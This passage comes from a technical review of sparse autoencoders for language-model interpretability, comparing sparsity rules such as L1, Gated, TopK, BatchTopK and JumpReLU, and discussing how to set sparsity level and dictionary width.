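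The effect was larger on image representations from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. The true factors are unknown here, so Tang and colleagues used the average representation of each ImageNet category as a stand-in. With 30 of these averages as anchors, recovery rose from 0% to about 24%. However, the averages may share a large component, because they all represent photographs. Pulling latents towards 30 of them could therefore bring those latents closer to the other averages too, without separating the categories' own factors. Anchoring also requires labels, so it can't help with factors nobody has thought of.

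### Group Bias Adaptation

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, control how often each latent is active. A latent that responds to half of all inputs can hardly represent a rare factor, while one that never responds gets no training signal. Their method, Group Bias Adaptation, has no sparsity penalty and works as follows:

1. Divide the latents into groups and give each group a target frequency. The default is ten groups, with targets from 10% down to 0.1% of inputs.
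2. Train the weights to reduce the reconstruction error, but leave the biases out of the gradient updates.
3. Every 50 updates, lower the bias of each latent that is active more often than its target, and raise the bias of each latent that is almost never active.

The method uses groups because some factors are more common than others. In simulations where half the factors were rarer than the rest, a version with one group recovered far fewer of the rare ones when they occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. With several groups, the method still learned a good part of the rare factors when they occurred less than 0.1 times as often. Chen and colleagues found that a latent reliably learns a factor when it activates as often as the factor occurs, which they call "neuron resonance" in the version of the paper published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

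#### The recovery proof

Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the algorithm recovers all the factors with high probability. This version has one group of latents, a fixed bias and the same weights for encoder and decoder. The result holds when the true atoms have random Gaussian entries and the SAE's output is so small that the latents do not influence one another during training.

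Each latent starts in a random direction. If there are enough latents, at least one will start noticeably closer to a given factor's atom than to any other atom. The negative bias makes this latent respond only to inputs with an unusually high reading, and these contain that factor more often than other inputs do. Each update moves the latent's weights towards the inputs it responds to. The other factors in those inputs vary and largely average out, so the latent moves closer to the factor's atom. Under the theorem's conditions, it points almost exactly along the atom after a constant number of updates.

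Unlike the local results for dictionary learning, this proof allows a random start, but its guarantee requires far more latents than factors. If every input has three equally strong factors, the number of latents has to grow roughly like m³, where m is the number of factors. A million factors would therefore require about 10¹⁸ latents. Simulations with interacting latents needed only a few per factor. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to competition between latents, which their proof leaves out. Once one latent reconstructs a factor, that factor disappears from the remaining error, so training no longer pushes other latents to learn it.

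The proof also requires that factors rarely occur together. For any two factors, the share of one factor's inputs that also contain the other must be well below 1/√m, where m is the number of factors. In simulations with 256 factors in 48 dimensions, recovery dropped sharply as this share approached 1/√256, or about 6%. For a million factors, 1/√m is 0.1%. Related factors in text, such as Djokovic and Wimbledon, would easily exceed that.

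#### Results on a language model

Chen and colleagues compared the full method with other SAEs on three layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model from Alibaba, using about 66,000 latents and 100 million tokens. At the same average number of active latents, the method's reconstruction error was clearly lower than that of SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, and about the same as that of SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active. The method also needed little tuning.

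Since the model's true factors are unknown, they also checked whether three training runs with different random starts found similar atoms. Group Bias Adaptation was more consistent than SAEs with a fixed number of active latents. L1 was even more consistent in three of four comparisons, and Group Bias Adaptation did best only among the 0.05% of latents with the highest maximum activations. Agreement between runs makes it less likely that an atom results from the random start, though the runs may share errors.

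## Sparsity rules in autoencoders trained on language models

Most SAEs for language models share one design. The encoder takes an activation y and computes u = W_e y + b, which has one entry per latent. A sparsity rule turns u into the code z, and the decoder reconstructs the activation as ŷ = Wz + c, where c is a learned constant vector. These SAEs differ mainly in the sparsity rule and in any penalty that training adds to the squared error ‖y − ŷ‖².

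A ReLU encoder amounts to one ISTA step with soft thresholding. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that replacing soft thresholding with hard thresholding gives JumpReLU, and that allowing at most k non-zero entries instead gives TopK. All three encoders also set negative readings to zero. The table shows the codes that different rules produce from the readings 5, 2, 0.4 and −3.

| Rule | Cost added to the squared error | Thresholding rule | Code |
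|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1, bias of −1 | λ times the sum of the strengths | Soft | (4, 1, 0, 0) |
| Gated, threshold of 1 | L1 penalty on a separate gate, plus a second squared error | Hard, if gate and strengths share weights | (5, 2, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU, threshold of 1 | λ times the number of active latents | Hard | (5, 2, 0, 0) |
| TopK, k = 2 | None | Keep the k largest | (5, 2, 0, 0) |
| AbsTopK, k = 2 | None | Keep the k largest in absolute value | (5, 0, 0, −3) |

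Comparisons between rules are fair only at equal L0, because an SAE can usually reconstruct better with more active latents. Besides the squared error, researchers often report the loss recovered, which measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstructions replace a layer's activations. Perfect reconstructions score 100%, and replacing the activations with zeros scores 0%.

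### ReLU with an L1 penalty

The SAEs that Bricken and colleagues trained in 2023 use the code z = ReLU(W_e y + b) and the loss

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m),

with atoms of length one. The gradient of the penalty pushes every active strength down at the same rate, λ, whether the strength is large or small. An inactive latent receives no gradient.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measure the resulting shrinkage in trained SAEs with the ratio

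γ = E‖ŷ‖² / E[ŷ·y],

where E is the average over inputs. Multiplying all reconstructions by 1/γ would minimise the squared error, so γ is 1 without shrinkage. SAEs with an L1 penalty had values below 1, and γ fell further as λ increased.

### Gated SAEs

Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that a ReLU encoder has two tasks: deciding which latents are active and estimating their strengths. The L1 penalty is useful for the first task but biases the second, so their Gated SAE separates them. A latent has a gate reading g_i and a magnitude reading. If g_i is positive, the code is the magnitude reading after a ReLU, and otherwise it is zero. The two readings share encoder directions but have their own biases and scales. This makes the encoder equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder, although the training loss is different:

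‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(ReLU(g₁) + … + ReLU(g_m)) + ‖y − ŷ_gate‖².

Here ŷ_gate is what the decoder would produce from the positive gate readings alone. The last term is necessary because the gate's on/off decision has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Without this term, only the penalty would train the gate, and it would push the gate towards closing. Training holds the decoder fixed when computing this term's gradient, so that the shrunken gate readings don't influence the atoms. In an ablation, letting this term update the decoder made the results worse.

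The second reconstruction adds up to 50% to the computation per training step, so the L1 SAEs were given 50% more latents to compensate. The Gated SAEs still had a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. At many sites they needed only half as many active latents for the same loss recovered. On the one-layer model and Pythia-2.8B, γ was close to 1. Human raters scored latents from both kinds of SAE as 0 (not interpretable), 1 (maybe) or 2 (interpretable). Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher, but the 90% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.26, so the result doesn't establish a difference.

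Correcting the strengths accounts for only a small part of the Gated SAE's gain. On the one-layer model, the researchers froze the encoder and decoder directions of a trained L1 SAE and learned a new scale and shift for each latent's strength. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap to the Gated SAE remained, so the Gated SAE must also have learned better directions. This fits the earlier examples in which L1 activates the wrong factors, since training adapts the atoms to whatever codes the encoder produces.

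### TopK and BatchTopK

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid the penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest readings for each input and sets the rest to zero, and the main training loss is just ‖y − ŷ‖². Gradients pass only through the selected latents, so this loss doesn't train a latent that is never among the k largest. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died. The researchers initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and add a small auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. With both measures, only 7% of latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4.

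At equal L0, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU with L1 and about as well as Gated. On GPT-2 Small, TopK reconstructions harmed the language model's predictions least when they replaced the original activations. The team at OpenAI also generated short word patterns to explain latents. These patterns captured over 1.5 times as large a share of the activations on TopK latents as on ReLU latents, with slightly more false alarms. This suggests that TopK removes many weak activations that don't fit a latent's main pattern.

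#### Re-optimising the strengths

Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by fixing the decoder and each input's set of active latents, then finding the nonnegative strengths that minimise the squared error. If the encoder underestimates active factors, these new strengths should be larger than the encoder's. They were larger on average in ReLU SAEs, but in TopK SAEs the changes were smaller and had no consistent direction, so TopK showed no sign of shrinkage.

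However, reconstruction improved noticeably for both types, so the strengths from a one-pass encoder are inaccurate even without shrinkage, as the amortisation gap would predict. Re-optimising closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK, which is consistent with the rescaling experiment on Gated SAEs. The test keeps the active latents and their atoms fixed, so it can't show whether either was correct.

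#### Sharing the budget across a batch

TopK uses k latents for every token, although some tokens probably need more than others. BatchTopK, which Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda proposed in 2024, keeps the largest readings across a batch, an average of k per input. For example, suppose k = 1 and two inputs have the readings (5, 4, 1) and (2, 1, 0.5). TopK keeps the 5 and the 2, while BatchTopK keeps the 5 and the 4, so the second input gets an empty code.

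BatchTopK is again trained on the squared error, often with an auxiliary term for dead latents, and gradients pass through the readings that are kept. After training, a latent's value should not depend on which other texts are in the batch. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual solution: estimate a fixed threshold during training, then keep every reading above it. With this threshold, BatchTopK becomes a JumpReLU with one threshold shared by all latents.

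### JumpReLU with an L0 penalty

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give every latent its own learned threshold θ_i. A reading above the threshold passes unchanged, and any other reading becomes zero. The loss is

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ × (number of active latents).

Ordinary gradients can't train the thresholds. On any single input, a tiny change in θ_i almost never moves a reading across the threshold, so the loss stays the same. Averaged over many inputs, though, raising the threshold slightly switches off a small share of the codes just above it. Each one that switches off saves λ but changes the reconstruction error. The gradient of the average loss is

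(average increase in error from dropping a code at the threshold − λ) × (density of readings at the threshold).

Training estimates this quantity from readings within a narrow window of width ε around the threshold. The backward pass uses a straight-through estimator, which replaces the true derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere, with artificial ones. Inside the window, it sets the derivative with respect to θ_i to −θ_i/ε for the code and −1/ε for the count of active latents. Outside the window, both are zero. A narrow window gives noisy estimates because few readings fall into it, and a wide one gives biased estimates. All other parameters receive gradients only from the reconstruction error.

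With a single unit-length atom, dropping a code of size θ raises the squared error by θ². If the L0 penalty is λ = 1 per nonzero code and the threshold is 0.8, keeping a code at the threshold reduces the error by only 0.64 but adds 1 to the penalty, so training raises the threshold. It settles at 1, or √λ in general, which is the hard-thresholding rule for the L0 penalty. Training reaches this rule without searching through combinations of atoms. With many overlapping atoms, the encoder still thresholds each reading separately, so it may not find the best combination.

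In SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on three layers of Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU consistently reconstructed activations better than Gated at equal L0, and as well as or slightly better than TopK. Five raters judged 405 latents and found the three types similarly interpretable. JumpReLU also takes less compute to train, since it needs neither Gated's second reconstruction nor TopK's sorting.

JumpReLU and TopK produced more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens. These made up less than 0.06% of all latents, or fewer than 80. But 80 such latents would account for at least 8 of the active latents on an average token, a noticeable share when L0 is below 100.

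### Penalties with a falling p, log penalties and other smooth curves

Another way to reduce shrinkage is to keep the ReLU encoder and replace the L1 penalty with a non-convex one. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues used the loss

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(z₁ᵖ + z₂ᵖ + … + z_mᵖ)

and gradually lowered p from 1 during training, adjusting λ along the way so that the penalty's overall strength did not jump. The gradient for an active latent is λp·zᵖ⁻¹. At p = ½, it is 5λ for a strength of 0.01 but only 0.25λ for a strength of 4, so the penalty removes weak codes and largely spares strong ones. Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on language models trained on chess and Othello games, where they could check latents against known properties of the board. It did better than a constant L1 penalty, but ordinary text offers no such list of properties.

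A log penalty adds λ ln(z_i + ε) for each latent, with a gradient of λ/(z_i + ε). Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* that this penalty, like L1, requires constraining or penalizing the decoder weights. Their method instead adds noise to the codes during training, which avoids the need to choose such a penalty and smooths away some bad local minima.

An early forum post, *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders*, used a different smooth approximation to L0 on GPT-2 Small. In one run, L0 was 6% lower and squared error about 30% lower than in a reference SAE with an L1 penalty. Both the new penalty and an added loss term that discouraged rarely active latents contributed to this improvement. Without the added term, at least half the latents died and the error was several times higher. Combining the term with an ordinary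 L1 penalty gave an error similar to the new method's, but L0 was about twice as high.

### The tanh penalty at Anthropic

In February 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported on SAEs trained with the penalty

(A/B) tanh(Bz_i)

for each latent, where A is the slope near zero. The SAEs had a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered than those with L1, often by a wide margin.

Their latents, however, were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to a larger number of frequently active latents, some of which were active on more than 10% of inputs. Varying A and B over a wide range didn't solve the problem, and even a large tanh penalty did not remove the frequent latents. This counts against one possible explanation, that L1 keeps latents rare by penalising strong activations, which tanh hardly does. If that were the reason, a large enough tanh penalty should have removed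 them too. Anthropic set the penalty aside. A brief trial of tanh in the post on GPT-2 Small found no such latents, so the problem may depend on the model or the training setup.

#### Second thoughts in June 2024

By June, Anthropic had compared standard L1 SAEs with Gated and TopK SAEs. Both newer types reconstructed activations much better at a given L0. The researchers counted how many latents were active on more than 1% and more than 0.1% of inputs:

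| SAE | L0 | Latents above 1% | Latents above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard, with L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |

Anthropic concluded that both newer methods, Gated and TopK, produce a larger number of dense latents than L1. TopK had more than the standard SAE at both cut-offs, even with k = 20. Gated had more only at the lower cut-off and had fewer above 1%.

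In a blind rating of 100 latents, the team found no discernible difference between the types. A run with k = 100 had dozens of dense latents, which were active on more than one token in ten, and most of these seemed uninterpretable. Dense latents looked less worrying at k = 20. Since the newer methods could reconstruct well with fewer active latents, the team recommended aiming for a lower L0. It also said the tanh penalty might not have been as harmful as it had thought, at least for large SAEs with very sparse codes, but it based this on the comparison with Gated and TopK, not on new results for tanh.

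#### The January 2025 recipe

Tanh returned in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), this time with a JumpReLU encoder. The loss is

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ_S Σ tanh(4z_i‖w_i‖) + λ_P Σ ReLU(θ_i − z_i)‖w_i‖,

where w_i is the atom of latent i. Multiplying by the atom's length makes it unnecessary to keep the atoms at length one. The last term is a small cost on inactive latents, which gives them a training signal and, according to Anthropic, greatly reduces the number of dead ones. The main settings are:

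- λ_S is between about 10 and 20, and rises linearly from zero over the whole of training.
- λ_P is 3 × 10⁻⁶.
- The thresholds start at about 1.1, with a straight-through window of width 2.
- The encoder biases start at values that make about 10,000 latents active per input.
- The activations are scaled to an average length of √d.
- The batch size is 32,768, and the default learning rate is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which falls to zero over the last fifth of training.

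Unlike Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Anthropic lets the straight-through gradients reach all parameters, not only the thresholds.

In the new recipe, the threshold makes the tanh penalty almost a count of active latents, at least early in training. A code just above the initial threshold, with an atom of typical initial length, already incurs about 99% of the maximum penalty. In the 2024 SAEs, by contrast, a code could be arbitrarily weak and lie on the steep part of the tanh curve. Anthropic did not publish a comparison with a plain L0 penalty alongside the recipe and said that it had not extensively tested each choice.

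### Are high-frequency latents errors?

An L0 penalty can be the same for a few frequent latents as for many rare ones. Average L0 is the sum of the frequencies with which latents are active, so one latent that is active on half of all inputs adds as much to the penalty as 50 latents that are each active on 1%. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a modified penalty for JumpReLU SAEs that also depends on how activity is spread across latents. Adding the square of each frequency, for instance, would increase the penalty by 0.25 for the single frequent latent but by only 0.005 for the 50 rare ones combined, so training would favour the rare ones.

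A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that frequent latents might span a dense subspace that the language model uses. If so, splitting them into rarer latents could raise interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's factors. The DeepMind researchers, who were then moving away from SAE work, agreed that this was plausible. They presented the penalty as a proof of concept, not as an improvement on standard JumpReLU training. *Jumping Ahead* had already raised a related concern, that JumpReLU SAEs might lose their reconstruction advantage over Gated SAEs if frequent latents were removed.

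*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, supports the objection. It reports that most latents active on over 10% of tokens come in pairs that point in opposite directions and are never active together. SAEs with different random starts learned different frequent latents, but these spanned the same subspace. A new SAE trained on activations with this subspace removed learned no frequent latents. This was the most informative test, because a training method that simply tended to produce frequent latents should have produced them here too.

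Some of the frequent latents tracked position in the text, and others responded to topic sentences or numerical data. The post on GPT-2 Small had also found frequent latents that depended on position.

These results suggest that the subspace is real, but they don't support treating each frequent latent as a separate factor. If several factors are active on most inputs, sparsity does little to determine their individual directions, so an SAE can describe the subspace with many different sets of atoms. This would explain why the latents changed between runs while the subspace did not. The modified penalty would make such latents rarer without resolving this ambiguity.

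### Opposite directions and signed codes

A nonnegative code can move the activation along an atom in only one direction. If a model represents "pressure too high" with a direction w and "pressure too low" with −w, a signed code could represent both with one latent, for example with strengths of 2 and −2, but a ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU or TopK SAE needs two latents with opposite atoms.

Such a pair has an inner product of −1, so the dictionary's coherence is 1 and the coherence guarantee does not cover even a single active factor. In practice the pair itself is harmless. Adding the same amount to both strengths leaves the activation unchanged, so the sparser choice is to set one of them to zero.

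Zhu and colleagues propose AbsTopK, which keeps the k readings with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. The loss is the squared error, and as in TopK, gradients pass through the selected latents. In one example, a latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

Across GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU at most sparsity levels. Changing individual latents can also make models refuse harmful requests. On one layer of Qwen3-4B, this raised the score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK, 78.2 with TopK and 79.1 with JumpReLU. AbsTopK also preserved slightly more of the model's general knowledge.

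The comparison favours AbsTopK in two ways. Its signed codes provide twice as many directions for the same number of latents. The researchers also adjusted JumpReLU's threshold by hand to vary its sparsity, although learning the thresholds is a central part of that method.

Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, address the first problem by giving a signed version of the Gated SAE half as many latents, 16,384 instead of 32,768. They trained both versions on three sites in each of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. At L0 = 64, the signed SAE explained between 0.8 percentage points less and 2.2 points more of the variance than the unsigned one, and its share of dead latents was 35 to 82 points lower.

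They also examined the meaning of the two signs in a blinded audit and rarely found a nameable opposition, like that between high and low pressure. The two signs of many latents seem to represent unrelated things. This makes it harder to recover factors, because a network may store unrelated factors in opposite directions, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did. A signed latent would merge two such factors, while a nonnegative SAE could give each its own latent. Signed latents may still be useful for control, because changing one from negative to positive steered the model's behaviour in both directions, while a pair of "opposite" nonnegative latents did not.

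### Comparisons and current use in 2026

*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) provides the clearest recent comparison at equal L0. On one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 latents and k = 32, TopK explained 68.1% of the variance and BatchTopK explained 68.0%. BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between tokens, but this made no real difference to reconstruction. JumpReLU explained 76.3%, but it had about 100 active latents per token, so its higher score does not show that its sparsity rule is better.

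ReLU still performs worse than the newer rules. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), ReLU SAEs with an average of 79 active latents reconstructed activations clearly less well than TopK SAEs with 80. In the same experiments, at an L0 of roughly 630 to 640, JumpReLU was slightly better than TopK in two of three settings and worse in the third. However, results from such dense codes are weak evidence of how the rules compare at the sparsity levels most researchers use.

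Researchers now mostly choose between JumpReLU and the TopK family. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses JumpReLU with an L0 penalty for the Qwen3 models. It cites JumpReLU's slight advantage over Gated and TopK in earlier work and the performance of Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* uses BatchTopK throughout. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses TopK by default. To check whether its findings depend on the sparsity rule, it also includes ReLU and Gated SAEs with penalties tuned towards an L0 of 64. None of these papers uses the log or falling-p penalty as its main method.

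The rest of the training recipe can matter more than the choice between these rules. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) measured how much removing individual latents disrupts a language model. On Gemma 2 2B, with equally many latents and similar L0 values, removing JumpReLU latents did somewhat more damage than removing TopK latents. A comparison across different models had shown the opposite. Two JumpReLU SAEs with different recipes differed far more, with median damage of 0.51 and 2.06 on the same logarithmic scale. This may be because the second SAE has longer atoms, so removing a latent of the same strength changes the activation more.

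## Setting the sparsity level and the number of factors

Whichever sparsity rule an SAE uses, the researcher has to choose its average L0 and its number of latents, or width. Ideally, L0 would equal the average k and the width would equal m. Since k and m are unknown for a real network, researchers rely on indirect signs.

### The sparsity-reconstruction plot

Researchers usually train SAEs at several values of L0 and plot reconstruction error against L0. They use the plot to compare sparsity rules and to choose an L0 beyond which more active latents seem to help little. For example, *AudioSAE* (2026) tried five values of k from 25 to 200 on audio models, with 8 and 32 times as many latents as dimensions. It chose k = 50 and the smaller width as the best compromise between error, sparsity and compute. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) fixed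 the width at four times the number of dimensions and picked the penalty weight that brought L0 closest to 50.

Such a plot can't reveal the true k. These are the squared errors that *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* reports for TopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Latents | L0 = 20 | L0 = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 3.11 | 2.50 |
| 16,384 | 2.63 | 2.08 |
| 65,536 | 2.35 | 1.82 |

Reconstruction error falls with more active latents and with more latents in total. The widest SAE does better with 20 active latents than the narrowest does with 40, so no particular error level corresponds to the true k. If every activation were an exact sum of k atoms and the SAE had the true dictionary, the error would reach zero at k. In practice, noise, missing factors and inaccurate encoders keep it above zero, and the curve of error against active latents has no clear corner. Gao and colleagues point out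 that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with k = 1, by having an atom for every possible direction. We could learn nothing about the factors from its latents.

### When L0 is too low

A low L0 can also make a wrong dictionary reconstruct better than the true one. Suppose two factors have the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) and always have strength 1. On 40% of inputs only the first is active, on another 40% both are active, and on the rest neither is. An SAE that can activate only one latent per input has an average squared error of 0.4 with the true atoms, because it misses a factor whenever both are active. If the SAE's first atom points along (0.6, 0.4) instead, the error is 0.31 when the first factor is alone and 0.08 when both are active, so the average falls to 0.15.

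This example comes from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). In it, the second factor never occurs without the first, but the effect doesn't depend on that. If all four combinations of the two factors being present or absent are equally common, the same tilt lowers the error from 0.25 to 0.10.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a more general result for orthogonal atoms and a TopK SAE without biases whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. If some inputs have more than k active factors, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. Tilting an atom slightly towards a factor that the SAE leaves out reduces the error in proportion to the tilt. The extra error on other inputs grows only with the square of the tilt, so a small enough tilt always reduces the total error. Taken literally, this result is a problem for TopK even when k equals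 the average number of active factors, since some inputs will have more. BatchTopK and JumpReLU can activate more latents on those inputs.

#### The toy experiments

In the first experiment, five factors had orthogonal atoms in 20 dimensions. Each factor was active on 40% of inputs, so two were active at a time on average, and the first was positively correlated with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five atoms. Another SAE started at the correct solution but had an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution during training, and its latents for the other four factors each picked up a positive component of the first factor's atom. They picked up a negative component when the correlations were negative, and none when the factors were uncorrelated.

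The theorem does not explain this dependence on correlation, because it implies a tilt towards the missing factor even when the factors are independent or negatively correlated. The results probably differ from the theorem because the trained SAEs have a bias, which can add the average missing amount of each factor to every reconstruction. Tilting an atom then helps only if the missing amount of a factor differs from its average when that atom's latent is active.

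Negative correlations are common in text because most topics rarely occur together. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of the Harry Potter factor.

A larger experiment had 50 factors in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active. An SAE with an L0 of 11 again learned the true atoms. At an L0 of 5, every latent was at least partly wrong, and the latents for frequent factors were the worst. Yet this SAE's squared error was 2.73, while the true dictionary's was 4.88 at the same L0. A researcher who relied on a sparsity-reconstruction plot would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

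Reconstruction is a poor guide to recovery on more realistic synthetic data too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark with correlated and overlapping factors. TopK with k = 20 explained 90% of the variance and BatchTopK with k = 100 explained 89%, but the average cosine similarity between a true atom and its closest learned atom was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK.

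### When L0 is too high

In the 50-factor experiment, an L0 of 18 did less damage than an L0 of 5. Many latents were still correct, but others mixed several factors. With 18 active latents for 11 active factors, most inputs have more active latents than they need. Mixed atoms can then cancel each other's errors, so good reconstruction does not require the true atoms.

It also matters whether training approaches the right L0 from above or below. When L0 started at 20 and fell gradually to 11, the SAE learned the correct atoms. When it started at 2 and rose to 11, many latents remained wrong, apparently because the early mixing had led to a local minimum.

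JumpReLU SAEs trained with Anthropic's 2025 recipe were less sensitive to the researcher's choice of sparsity setting. Their L0 stayed close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of penalty weights.

### Estimating L0 from the overlaps between atoms

The true atoms of a real network are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of learned atoms. If two atoms each contain a component of 0.3 from the same third factor, their inner product rises by 0.09. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017, so widespread mixing of this kind should be detectable. In the 50-factor experiment, the average similarity was lowest at the true L0. This remained roughly true when the 50 factors were in a 40-dimensional space.

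The researchers then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the average overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on sparse probing peaked at about the same L0. Sparse probing measures how well a classifier using only a few latents can detect labelled properties of a text, here across more than 100 tasks. On another Gemma layer, the overlap was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. The researchers concluded that most SAEs in use are too sparse, because most of the public ones they checked had an L0 below 100.

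The case that a low L0 causes mixing is strong, but the estimate of 200 is less certain. On the first Gemma layer, the overlap reached its minimum somewhere in a wide, nearly flat range above 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using overlap more to rule out bad values than to find the best one. A low overlap also doesn't show that the atoms are correct, since random atoms would score well too. The agreement with sparse probing is useful evidence, but a higher L0 also lets weakly active factors through, which could help a classifier even if the atoms are no purer.

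It may also be impossible to recover so many factors. Recovering k active factors out of m takes an estimated 2k ln(m/k) dimensions, where the constant of about 2 comes from simulations. For 200 active factors out of 32,768, this gives roughly 2,000 dimensions, just within Gemma's 2,304. If the model has a million factors, the estimate rises to 3,400, and even L1 minimisation with the true dictionary would often fail.

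Other measures favour different sparsity levels. On GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found that probing scores rose and then fell as k increased, while simple word patterns explained latents better at low k. In 2024, Anthropic advised aiming for a lower L0 because it was concerned about latents that are active on a large share of tokens.

A single L0 may not suit all latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some Gemma latents were purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others were more mixed. They suspect that JumpReLU did better than BatchTopK on sparse probing at high L0 because it has a separate threshold for each latent.

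### Too few latents: feature hedging

An SAE that is too narrow also mixes factors. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this with two orthogonal factors and a one-latent SAE. In one experiment, the first factor was active on 25% of inputs, and the second was active on a fifth of those inputs and no others. The direction with the lowest squared error for this data contains 0.24 times as much of the second atom as of the first, and the trained latent had a ratio of about a quarter. Increasing the L1 penalty did not help, because including the second factor never made the latent active on additional inputs.

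A strong enough L1 penalty did prevent mixing when the second factor could also occur alone but was more likely to occur with the first. When the factors were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative component of the second factor regardless of the penalty. When the factors were independent, the latent was correct, and the SAE's bias included the second factor at a strength of 0.2, equal to its frequency. This supports the earlier explanation of why mixing at low L0 depends on correlation.

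To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy without the new latents. If the old atoms contained parts of the factors that the new latents represent, they should lose those parts, so the difference between the old atoms in the two SAEs should point along the new atoms. On Gemma 2 2B, this effect was largest in SAEs with up to 4,096 latents. It declined with width but was still above chance at 65,536 latents.

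A single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. This fits the idea that the existing latent had merged a broad factor with a narrower one. However, this measure of change can also detect shifts unrelated to merged factors. If several latents cover a curved shape, such as the one formed by the days of the week, adding another could move its neighbours.

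The best L0 depends on the SAE's width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on the 50-factor data, the atoms were purest near an L0 of 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common factors are active on average. Even at that L0, hedging left some factors mixed within atoms. Widening an SAE reduces hedging but worsens absorption, where a specific latent suppresses a more general one.

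### Too many latents: feature splitting

In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one broad latent in a smaller one. In 2023, for example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE, it split into latents for base64 letters, base64 digits and base64-encoded ordinary text.

A larger SAE may split a latent into several because it has found finer factors that the network really uses. But *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies of factors, so splitting doesn't show that the network lacks the broad factor. The number of latents in use is therefore a poor estimate of the number of factors, m. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) studied transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input, with about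 4,000 and 32,000 latents. The number in use grew almost in proportion to the number available, and further tests suggested that the additional latents were mostly splits. The paper's own method, which decomposes the model's weights, used 6,500 to 7,000 components however many were available. This number is stable, but it doesn't estimate m either, because components of the weights are not the same as factors in the activations.

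*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent splitting by adding a penalty when latents with similar atoms are active together. It reports less splitting and absorption, with no loss in reconstruction quality. The penalty could do harm, though, if true factors with similar atoms often occur together, as "Christmas" and "December" might.

### No single width gives the basic units

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives two kinds of evidence against researchers' hope that a large enough SAE would find a network's canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of factors that don't divide further.

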